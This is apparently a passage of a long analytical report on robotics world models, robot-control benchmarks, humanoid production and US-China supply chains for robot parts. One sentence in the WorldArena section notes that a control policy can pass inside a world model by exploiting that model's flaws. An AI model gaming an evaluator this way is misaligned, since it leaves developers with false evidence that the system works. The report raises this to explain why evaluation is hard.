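The model trained on about 403,000 hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view, and on far less robot data, consisting of 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots and 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers. When Nvidia increased the amount of human video in one experiment, robots' average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Progress includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't a success rate. The improvement supports the main argument for world-action models,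 that they can learn from ordinary video. These figures don't include a comparison with a model without prediction trained on the same robot data.

Nvidia also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration, and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. The 95% rate may matter more to a factory, where someone can spend three minutes showing a robot what to do. The 40% rate is the better guide to how a robot would perform in a home, where new situations come up all day.

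Some skills learned from other bodies transferred to robots. After training on human demonstrations alone, a robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper in 65% of attempts. A robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts, though its training data for that task came only from hand-held grippers. In a longer assembly job with three kinds of toy, the system completed 97 or 98 out of 100 of each, with a separate reasoning model that planned the steps and checked the results.

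These are the best real-world results for a model that predicts the future, and they come from the company that sells it. Nvidia planned to release the model's weights in December, so other laboratories should be able to repeat the tests. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists Skild AI and FieldAI among the robotics companies using Nvidia's new tools, which is evidence of commercial interest but not of reliability.

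Evidence from smaller models is more modest. Balestriero's LeWAM also ran on physical robots, where it was competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations. Its large improvements over other world models were in planning.

### What near-perfect scores can hide

LIBERO is a popular benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does 40 household-style tasks, such as putting pots on a stove. By 2025 many models scored above 95%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot models, nearly all of them vision-language-action models, and changed one thing at a time: the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise, or the layout of the objects.

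| Model | Original test | New camera angle | New starting position | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 30.2% | 29.4% |

WorldVLA wasn't robust even though its training includes world modelling, so learning to predict isn't enough to make a model robust. Rewording the instructions made fairly little difference to the models' performance. When the researchers deleted the instructions altogether, one model still did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots often kept reaching for the soup. The models had apparently learned where things usually were and what usually happened next, and relied little on the instructions.

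Scores have risen considerably in a year. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a world-action model that succeeds in 87.8% of the altered tasks overall. When the arm starts in a new position, it succeeds 96.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for the best of the ten models in 2025. It still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects. But the runner-up, at 85.7%, is π0.5, a vision-language-action model, so both kinds of model now handle changes much better. Developers also now know which changes the benchmark makes, and the tests still take place in simulation.

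### Do machines that act need world models?

In July 2026, LeCun explained why he regards LLMs as a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He argues that a system can't really be an agent unless it can foresee the consequences of its actions, and that it should learn to do so by watching the world. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field by Jiang (2026), presents this alongside cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's view that intelligence works by running a world model in the head, which avoids serious mistakes in reality. Jiang also describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on New York taxi routes. The model gave sensible directions between two points but did badly when it had to take a detour, as if it had learned the routes without learning how the streets connect.

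Li, who ranks simulation above the other kinds of world model, takes a similar view on geometric grounds. Chen Jianyu, who founded the Chinese humanoid company Robot Era and teaches at Tsinghua University, makes a more practical case. He told reporters in June that video holds much richer information than language about how objects interact, and is closer to how a robot perceives the world, according to Liu (2026), in *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up*. All three run or chair companies that depend on this view being right.

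The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Jiang also cites, says that "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks. In her view, nobody has settled what such a model should represent, or shown that an internal picture of physical reality would give a machine the flexible intelligence that supporters hope for. She also criticizes LLMs, saying they make many mistakes about maps and space.

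The case for language-based models rests mainly on what they can already do. At the launch of GR00T 2, Nvidia's head of robotics research, Jim Fan, joked that winter was coming for people in the field. If a general model like GPT-6 Astra can control a robot directly, there may be little reason to build a separate model for robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a robot-control benchmark, and Anthropic reported 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the two-armed tasks in another, RoboDojo, according to Yi. These scores suggest that language-based models are not at a dead end in the physical world.

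Speed is the obvious obstacle to controlling robots with GPT-6 Astra. It took 18.56 seconds for each decision, while the fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. A robot that takes 18 seconds to decide can plan how to clear a table but can't stop a cup from sliding off it. This may be temporary, since AI models tend to get faster. World models have had the same problem, with V-JEPA 2 needing 16 seconds per action.

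The most informative evidence comes from an experiment in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They note that the two kinds of robot model differ in several ways at once, so a gap between their scores doesn't show which difference caused it. They therefore kept each model's design the same and changed only what it had to predict during training. Some versions learned actions alone, others also learned to generate future images, and a third group learned to predict a compressed description of the future, much as a JEPA does. The table gives success on LIBERO-Plus, with the best result for the third group.

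| Starting model | Actions only | Plus future images | Plus compressed future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | 45.6% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Image generator | 61.4% | 65.3% | 80.0% |

Learning to predict the future clearly helped the models, and they didn't need to generate images of it. When the video-based model was trained to describe the present instead, it gained nothing over learning actions alone. The image-based model gained something from describing the present, but more from predicting the future. This supports LeCun's view that prediction is important but doesn't have to be done in pixels.

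The results give less support to the view that language-based models are the wrong place to start. With the same kind of training, a robot model built on a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 81.1%. That is one point from the score of the best model built on an image generator, a difference that could easily be chance over 1,506 attempts. After training, Yu and colleagues also remove the part that predicts the future, so the finished robot has learned from prediction but has no world model to plan with.

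The benefit also depended on the test. On a benchmark of two-armed tasks, replacing generated video with the compressed future raised the score only from 91.2% to 91.4%.

So for short tasks in familiar kinds of scene, a robot can do well without comparing possible futures before it moves. LeCun's argument is stronger for long tasks in unfamiliar places, where a machine has no similar demonstration to copy and a wrong move has serious consequences. Few of these experiments test those conditions, and the long planning tasks that come closest still have high failure rates. Developers are also combining the two approaches. Genie 4 relies on Gemini for planning, and GR00T 2 assembled toys under the direction of a reasoning model. Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese world-model company Shengshu, expects the two to merge, and compares them to the parts of the brain that handle language and movement,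 according to Science and Technology Daily.

If that happens, world models could matter a great deal without replacing LLMs. It would also be hard to tell how much each contributed to a robot's success.

### Five years behind language models?

Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (August 2026) reported on the World Robot Conference in Beijing. The headline's figure comes from one speaker, Zhang Jianzhong, head of the chip maker Moore Threads, who said that the basic models for embodied AI are "at least five years behind" those for language.

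Zhang gave two main reasons. First, most vision-language-action models have only around seven billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), while LLMs reached hundreds of billions years ago, and many teams train their robot models on a few dozen graphics processors or fewer. Second, data about physical actions is scarce. Zhang expects the next big advances to need thousands or tens of thousands of processors. His company makes graphics processors, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction, though it may still be correct.

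However, a model's size doesn't reliably predict its ability. Qwen3.5-2B has about two billion parameters and did as well as any other model in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Another speaker in Beijing, Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich, doubted that robots need enormous amounts of data. His team has robots watch people slice bread or sort oranges and work out the purpose of the task. He thinks this knowledge can then be transferred from one robot to another. GR00T 2's jump from 40% to 95% after five demonstrations partly fits his view, but the model had already been trained on more than 400,000 hours of video.

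A lag of exactly five years would put embodied AI in August 2026 where LLMs were in August 2021, about fifteen months before ChatGPT. Specialists took LLMs seriously then, but most of the public had never used one. Zhang's estimate is compatible with the April warning, which is about what governments do in that period. But he said "at least" five years, and robots may not follow the same path, because somebody has to build, sell and maintain each one, whereas OpenAI could offer its chatbot to millions of people through a web page within days. Experts at the conference thought that large-scale use was three to eight years away, depending on the application.

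### What investors expect

Investors are betting on a shorter wait, or at least on a large eventual return. Physical AI companies raised $7.38 billion in publicly disclosed funding in the first seven months of 2026, according to CB Insights figures cited by Science and Technology Daily. They raised $3.77 billion in all of 2025, so the monthly average has more than tripled.

The investment reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence of what the systems can do. LeCun's AMI Labs raised its $1.03 billion before it had published H-JEPA. The total also covers physical AI as a whole, and some investors may be more interested in the robots than in world models. The money may still help bring about the progress investors expect, because it pays for processors, robots and people to collect data.

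## How far ahead is China in robotics?

China is far ahead of the United States in factory robot installations and humanoid sales. American factories still have more robots per worker, and neither country has a clear lead in the software that controls robots. The Decoder says China is "already pulling ahead in robotics" but doesn't specify by which measure.

### Robots in factories

Industrial robots are the kind used in car plants and electronics factories. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes most of them as fixed machines with a single purpose, such as assembly or sorting. Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. US factories installed almost 38,500, up 12%, and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market.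 China installed about nine times as many as the United States, and its share of installations worldwide rose from 54% to 59% in a year.

Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of these robots, or 55%, down from 57% in 2024. Foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and came to about 159,000, roughly four times the entire US market. The total is good evidence of how fast Chinese factories are automating, but weaker evidence of how good Chinese robot makers are.

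China has fewer industrial robots per manufacturing worker than the United States. In 2024 the United States had 307 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees and ranked eighth, while China had 166 and ranked 22nd, according to the International Federation of Robotics. South Korea ranked first with 1,220. Older articles often give a much higher figure for China because the federation put it at 470 for 2023, before it switched to newer Chinese labour statistics. China has about two million industrial robots, so a density of 166 implies around 120 million manufacturing workers.

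China's robot density, the number of robots per worker, grew by 17% in a year, while North America's grew by 4%. If both rates continued, China would pass the United States around 2030. Density shows how automated a typical factory is, but the totals probably matter more for the April warning, because a country that installs 354,000 robots a year supports many more parts makers, technicians and engineers than one that installs 38,500.

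### Humanoids shipped

Humanoids are a tiny part of Chinese robot production. According to MERICS, China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, and 556,000 industrial robots.

Production has grown quickly since then, but estimates of the growth differ. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports a count by the research firm Smart Analytics Global for the first half of 2026. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports another by the research firm IDC, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a third. Two Chinese industry bodies arrived at much higher totals, one reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and the other in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid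 robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 86% for the five largest makers, all Chinese |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 95% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | Not given |
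| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 (China) | Over 40,000, from China only | 97% |

Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. For example, Counterpoint's figures include the Chinese company Galbot, whose newest model has two arms but moves on wheels. The firms also disagree about individual makers. IDC credits Unitree with roughly 5,000 robots, while Counterpoint credits it with more than 7,000. The number of humanoids is quite uncertain, but the Chinese share is about the same in every count that reports it in full.

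Reports of the IDC data also include a lower percentage, 77.9%, but they disagree about what it measures. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) treats it as China's share of the robots shipped, while Koetsier treats it as the share bought by customers in China. Koetsier's reading fits the other counts better. If it is right, at least 17% of the world's new humanoids, or more than 4,000 robots, were Chinese machines sold abroad.

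On the same data, makers outside China shipped only about 1,250 humanoids in total in those six months. Boston Dynamics, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, three of the best-known American companies, shipped about 150 each in 2025, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker, shipped 5,168 that year, according to data from the research firm Omdia reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). That is more than ten times the three American companies' combined total.

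Global humanoid robot shipments kept growing over the summer. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). *The global humanoid robot index*, from the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, reports that AgiBot's market share fell from 43% to 28.8% as its rivals grew.

The average price of a humanoid also fell, to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026 from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to Koetsier. Nearly all these robots were Chinese, so the average mostly reflects Chinese prices. Some of the fall may come from a shift towards smaller models, for which Counterpoint reports strong demand.

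American makers sell too few robots for a comparable average price. Individual prices suggest a gap, though the products aren't equivalent. In 2025 the Californian company 1X offered Neo, an adult-sized household robot, for $20,000, while Unitree's cheapest humanoid, which is child-sized, cost about $5,900.

### How many of them do useful work?

More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance jobs, for instance in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IDC's breakdown is similar, with 69% going to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres. That share was 83.8% a year earlier, so humanoids are moving into other work, but from a low starting point.

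TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a very different breakdown, with over 70% in industrial and commercial use. The disagreement may be mostly about labels, because "commercial" could include a dancing robot hired by a shopping centre.

Dancing robots earn money, and AgiBot's X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robot performers. But a robot can dance a fixed routine without a world model.

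Factory work is harder for humanoids. The founder of UBTech, another large Chinese maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS. A robot working at half a person's speed would match one worker's output by running two shifts a day, but it would have to be cheap and reliable to save the factory money.

American companies also have some small-scale evidence of useful work. In an 11-month pilot at a BMW plant, Figure's second humanoid moved more than 90,000 components, according to The Next Web. The publication argues that Western makers have concentrated on handling objects and Chinese makers on walking and running. That may be truer of the most famous demonstrations than of the whole industry, since AgiBot has robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, and Galbot has tested a robot at the battery maker CATL.

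### The Beijing half-marathon

The Beijing half-marathon that The Decoder cited as evidence of China's progress took place on 19 April 2026. Lightning, a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor, ran the 21.1 km in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning averaged about 25 km an hour, roughly three times the speed of the robot that won in 2025.

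The course had more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow stretches, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The robots set off 30 seconds apart, in a separate lane from the human runners. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and noted any penalties or battery changes.

Lightning steered itself, as did about 40% of the robots. A second Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, finished faster, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. To encourage autonomy, the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised that robot's time to 57 minutes and 59 seconds.

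The robots' autonomy had limits. They ran a pre-mapped route with support crews behind them, according to Particle.news' *Honor’s ‘Lightning’ Robot Runs Half Marathon in 50:26, Beating the Human Record*. Lightning hit a barricade near the finish and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

Lightning was also far from typical. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*, put the completion rate at just over 45%, although The Next Web describes failures in the race as exceptions. The rate in 2025 was about 30%.

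The result is still impressive engineering. Motors heat up when they work hard, and a robot that runs for 50 minutes has to get rid of that heat. Lightning's motors produce up to 400 newton-metres of torque (turning force), and a pump moves more than four litres of coolant a minute. Its joints also have to survive thousands of impacts, and its control software has to correct its balance at every stride. An Honor engineer told Liu and Hu that the company could reuse the cooling and structural technology in industrial robots, much as carmakers learn from racing. The time is weaker evidence of battery performance, because teams could change batteries during the race.

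But Lightning didn't have to use its hands or decide what to do next. Honor's engineers describe software that combines readings from several sensors and controls motion, and the published accounts don't mention a world model. Alan Fern, an Oregon State University roboticist cited by Smithsonian magazine, thinks the race reflects the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance. He adds that it is much less obvious how running speed turns into productivity. That seems right, so the race is better evidence for Wald's worry about hardware than for a Chinese lead in world models.

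### What the Chinese state contributes

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 includes faster development of humanoid robots and their uses. The Next Web reports that the plan lists embodied intelligence among ten "new industry tracks". The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-Powered Robots Core of National Strategy* describes the aim as shifting AI research towards physical applications.

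In February 2026 China's industry ministry also published standards for humanoids and embodied AI, which more than 120 research institutions and manufacturers had drafted. The ministry wants international standards bodies to adopt Chinese standards by 2028. If they do, foreign makers may have to design robots to specifications their Chinese competitors wrote.

Some of the demand for Chinese humanoids comes from public bodies, so it doesn't show that businesses find the robots worth their price. Government data centres are among the main buyers in IDC's figures, and authorities in cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have set up "data factories" to collect recordings for training robots.

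The amount of public money going into Chinese robotics is hard to establish. By Reuters' count, the state allocated more than $20 billion to the sector in the year to May 2025. The Next Web cites a state-backed fund of one trillion yuan ($138 billion) for humanoids, industrial automation and embodied AI. But when Chinese officials announced the venture fund in March 2025, they said it would attract close to that sum over 20 years, partly from private investors, and would also cover fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen storage. Reuters' figure is therefore the better guide to what robotics has received.

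Jane Heffner, the president of the International Federation of Robotics, credits China's success in modernizing its industry to a national robotics strategy begun ten years ago, according to Xinhua. Her federation represents the robot industry, which benefits from such strategies. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to automate. Car factories in China installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and the federation expects labour shortages to keep demand growing. The strategy probably sped up a change that was already under way.

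### Is China investing too much?

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, warned that with more than 150 companies making humanoid robots, very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research.

The sums involved give the warning some support. The Next Web cites a projection that China's humanoid industry will be worth about $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, a small fraction of the $20 billion Reuters counted, though that money wasn't only for humanoids. Private investors are also investing quickly. Spirit AI, a Hangzhou start-up that makes robot control software, raised money four times in three months, according to The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking*.

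Nobody knows how large the market for humanoids will become. In April 2026 IDC (2026) forecast that makers would ship more than 510,000 in 2030, and by September it had raised the figure by almost half, to more than 750,000. Companies deciding whether to build factories can't rely much on a forecast that changes so quickly.

Some Chinese robotics companies are doing well. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot's revenue in the first half was nearly 2 billion yuan, almost double its total for all of 2025.

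Even if many of the 150 companies fail, China won't necessarily lose its lead. The survivors could hire the failed companies' engineers and buy their equipment, and they would face less competition. Overinvestment is a serious risk for investors, but it's a poor reason for American policymakers to expect China to fall back.

### Who has the better software?

In June 2026 Chinese companies held first place in several rankings of robot software, The Star reported. One of them was Manifold AI, a start-up whose world model, WorldScape-0.2, finished above one of Nvidia's on the WorldArena benchmark.

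Manifold won a track that tests how well world models evaluate policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. Testing a policy on a real robot is slow and may break things, so developers can instead run it inside a world model and see whether it succeeds there. A good evaluator passes the policies that would work in reality and fails the others. This is difficult because a policy can succeed in a world model by exploiting the model's flaws, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in the shooting game. The track doesn't test whether the model can control a robot or draw a convincing scene.

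The Nvidia model in the comparison was Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Nvidia had launched its successor, Cosmos 3, only days earlier, so Manifold had beaten the previous generation. WorldScape-0.2 also ranked first on WorldScore, a scene-generation benchmark that Fei-Fei Li co-wrote, but the rival The Star names there is WonderJourney, a Stanford and Google project from 2023. A leaderboard ranks only the models entered, and the best American ones may be missing.

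Spirit AI's result is more telling. Its control model, Spirit v1.6, ranked first on RoboArena, which tests general-purpose robot policies in the real world. It scored 1,924, ahead of a version of Nvidia's new Cosmos 3 on 1,881 and an older Nvidia model on 1,763. Nvidia helped create RoboArena with Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, so the Chinese company had no home advantage. But the margin was small, and the second-place Nvidia model was partly Chinese, since Cosmos 3 builds on models from Alibaba.

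Given these rankings, it is hard to argue that China is strong only in robot hardware and the United States only in the AI models that control it. But the rankings date from June, before Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 in November, so they don't establish a lasting Chinese lead.

People in the Chinese industry are less pleased with their software than the rankings might suggest. *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports that insiders at a July conference in Shanghai said Chinese robotics companies lacked enough data and a good "brain". Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president of AgiBot, said there was far less data about the physical world than LLMs have to learn from, which was holding back the training of world models. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of Ace Robotics, said companies had put too few robots to work in real settings, where the data comes from.

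Both men complain about how far robots have to go, and neither compares China with the United States. American companies have the same problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called data "the hardest problem" for robotics in June, and China may find it easier to solve because it has more robots in use. Their complaints are good evidence that China's large lead in humanoid sales hasn't yet produced capable humanoids, but they don't show that the United States is ahead in software.

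Better evidence of American strength comes from general AI models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both did well on robot-control benchmarks without being built for robots, though GPT-6 Astra was slow. Amazon has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and runs it on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub. The model is about nine times the usual size. Omdia ranks Chinese companies first for shipments but puts Figure and Tesla in its top tier for product competitiveness, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). That article is based on a report by China's state news agency.

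The United States is also strong in chips. Nvidia's processors are the usual choice for training large AI models. TechNode reported that Nvidia's rival AMD agreed in September to buy Li's company, World Labs, for $8.2 billion. But American chip companies also want Chinese customers. Nvidia announced a partnership with Unitree in the week of the RoboArena result. Chinese robots may therefore also benefit from American chips, as far as US export rules allow.

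## Could the United States build the "brain" and lack the body?

Wald's worry about hardware starts from an American success. As The Decoder summarises it, a breakthrough in world models would supply the machines' brain, but the country would then be unable to get the parts for the body. The summary doesn't set out his reasoning beyond a comparison with 5G, but the conclusion depends on three premises:

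- World models are useful mainly inside machines that act, such as robots.
- Those machines need parts that the United States doesn't make at scale and can't easily buy from friendly countries.
- Whoever makes and uses the machines gains the profit, along with the data for training better models.

### Uses that don't need a robot

World models already have customers who don't own robots. Zhang and colleagues describe renderers, which serve architects and film-makers, as the most commercially mature kind of world model, and planners, which control machines, as the least mature. They also expect world models to make simulation cheaper. An aerospace firm could test a new wing before building a prototype, and a hospital could model how patients would move through a redesigned emergency department. An American company could sell this software without importing any mechanical parts.

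Even so, they think the long-term value of world models lies in helping machines operate safely. A witness statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) goes further, saying that leadership in chips and models alone "will not be sufficient", because the country that puts AI to use best will benefit most. So Wald's argument requires only that world models be less valuable outside machines than in them.

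But the machines don't have to be humanoids. *Physical AI*, the CSET primer, reports that four companies make about 75% of the world's industrial robots: ABB of Switzerland, Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, and Kuka, a German firm with a Chinese owner (VerWey, 2026). Almost 65% of US robotics imports come from three allies, Japan, Germany and South Korea, and only 4.2% from China, according to manufacturers' figures in *Sinew*, The Body Problem's analysis of US trade data and company filings. If better world models made factory arms much more capable, the United States could keep buying them from the same countries, so Wald's fear is more plausible for humanoids.

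### What is inside a humanoid?

Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Sensors account for 10–20%, computers for 10–15%, and the frame and the battery for 5–10% each.

A typical actuator contains an electric motor, whose magnets make it powerful for its size, and a gear reducer, which trades the motor's speed for turning force. It also has bearings, an encoder to measure the joint's angle, and a driver board to control the current. These parts have to be precise because errors grow along the limb. If a shoulder gear has half a degree of play, a hand 60 cm away can be off by about 5 mm.

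McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* (2026) gives each country's share of production capacity for four of these parts. A dash means that the country's share, if any, is included under "Elsewhere".

| Part | China | Japan | Germany | South Korea | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets for motors | 90% | 3% | – | – | 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | – | – | 15% |
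| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | – | – | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | – | 15% | – | 35% |

Magnets are the clearest case of dependence. The strongest ones contain rare earths, and China does 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and most of the processing. In October 2025 the Chinese government announced that companies anywhere would need a licence to trade magnets, or products made with them, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of the contents. Nearly all such magnets contain one of these two rare earths, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. China then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. New mines won't remove this leverage soon, since a rare-earth mining project outside China takes about eight years on average. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages have already affected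 production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid.

The leading supplier of gears is the Japanese company Harmonic Drive, which makes strain-wave gears that are compact and have almost no play. Estimates of its market share vary, probably because they define the market differently. The figure is 50% in a supply-chain report from Humanoid.guide (2026), 80% in VerWey's primer, and about 85% in The Body Problem's analysis. The group also has factories in Massachusetts and Germany, so some production already takes place in the United States. Humanoid.guide puts China's share of these gears at 42%, and Chinese makers such as Leaderdrive are catching up.

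Joints that push instead of turning need precision screws. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026). Planetary roller screws, which carry heavier loads, are harder to find. McKinsey expects shortages because few companies make them and buyers have few substitutes.

China is also strong in some sensors. *China dominates the physical AI race* estimates China's share of the market for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, at 70%. Robots can often use cameras instead, and Sony of Japan is a leading camera supplier. But only a few specialist firms make force sensors, and each sensor needs careful calibration.

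Batteries look easier to replace. South Korea's LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI and Japan's Panasonic make cells in large volumes, as does China's CATL, and McKinsey rates the risk of a bottleneck as low. Rhodium Group, however, counts batteries among the goods China could withhold. Both may be right, because China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and a Korean cell may contain material refined there.

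The United States is strongest in the robot's main computer. Most humanoid makers, including the big Chinese ones, use Nvidia's Jetson modules or similar products. A humanoid may also contain about 1,000 simpler chips, which control motors and manage power. China's share of production of these older chip types rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025, but American, European and Japanese firms still lead in the higher-grade versions for cars and industry.

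### China's missing parts

China can't build the best robots alone either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) found that Chinese firms make only 30% of the components for the country's robots. They make 80–90% of the mid-range ones, but China imports half its advanced sensors, 70% of its actuators and 90% of its ball screws. VerWey suspects that such figures overstate the foreign share, because many Chinese parts makers sell only at home and aren't listed on a stock exchange, so analysts miss them.

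A Chinese industry ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A for key components, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. American companies get an A for computing and for complete robot hands. On this evidence, Wald is right that the United States is weak in components, but Japan is the strongest country. An American company could build a very good humanoid using parts from Japanese and German suppliers, with magnets the main exception.

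The United States already relies on foreign factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, for its lead in AI chips, and that hasn't stopped American companies from leading in AI. Relying on an ally is still a risk, but it is less risky than relying on a rival.

### What would a humanoid cost without Chinese parts?

Price is a bigger obstacle than access. In 2025 the parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, according to Morgan Stanley figures that *Humanoid Buy #2*, an investment newsletter, quotes second-hand (Trader Joe, 2026). The newsletter gives only the totals, but if McKinsey's 40–60% cost share for actuators applies to the non-Chinese robot, its actuators cost $52,000 to $78,000, more than all the parts of the Chinese-supplied one.

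Humanoid.guide says Chinese strain-wave gears have a cost advantage of 30–70%. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts that a humanoid will cost about $50,000 in rich countries by 2050, but as little as $15,000 in poorer countries that use Chinese suppliers. A forecast for 2050 is mostly guesswork, but it shows that the bank doesn't expect the cost gap to close.

American companies have responded in different ways. Tesla reportedly buys actuators, gears and screws from Chinese firms, some of which are building factories in Thailand. Sun reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts doubted Tesla could meet its target of $20,000 per robot without China. Figure designs nearly all its parts itself and assembles its robots in a California factory that can make 12,000 a year. Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis, a South Korean car-parts maker. The Californian company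 1X aims to be making more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*.

The Body Problem points out that Tesla's Chinese suppliers assemble actuators for Optimus partly from Japanese and European components, so China doesn't make everything in the robot. Tesla had other options, and apparently chose these suppliers because they were cheaper, faster and already producing in volume.

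Chinese parts are cheap largely because Chinese factories make so many of them. Electric cars use similar motors, magnets, bearings and electronics, so humanoid makers can share suppliers with a huge industry. An American company that ships 150 humanoids a year can't offer a gear maker enough business to justify a new production line. As long as the parts stay expensive, few customers want the robots.

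A breakthrough in world models could end this deadlock, which is a weakness in Wald's argument. If humanoids suddenly became useful, orders would rise and suppliers outside China would have a reason to expand. Makers of motors and electronics could adapt existing production lines fairly quickly, but gear makers need special tools and long testing before customers accept their products, and rare-earth mines take most of a decade to develop. Chinese suppliers would get more orders too, and they would start from a larger base. A breakthrough is therefore more likely to make American humanoids scarce and expensive for several years than to leave the United States permanently short of hardware.

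### Who makes the money?

Unitree's gross margin is the best evidence that the profit goes to the robot's maker. The margin is still roughly 60%, even though the company's average selling price has fallen to about $25,000, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). That implies each robot costs about $10,000 to produce, which leaves about $15,000 for research, overheads and profit.

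Unitree may be unusual, since MERICS describes many Chinese humanoid companies as burning money in a price war. Suppliers can profit without making robots. Nvidia earns money from Chinese humanoids whichever maker wins, much as it does from AI companies. McKinsey expects the advantage to go to companies that supply whole subsystems, such as a complete actuator or control computer. The United States could therefore earn a lot from robots that other countries build, but the factory jobs would be elsewhere.

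### Do robots in use produce better models?

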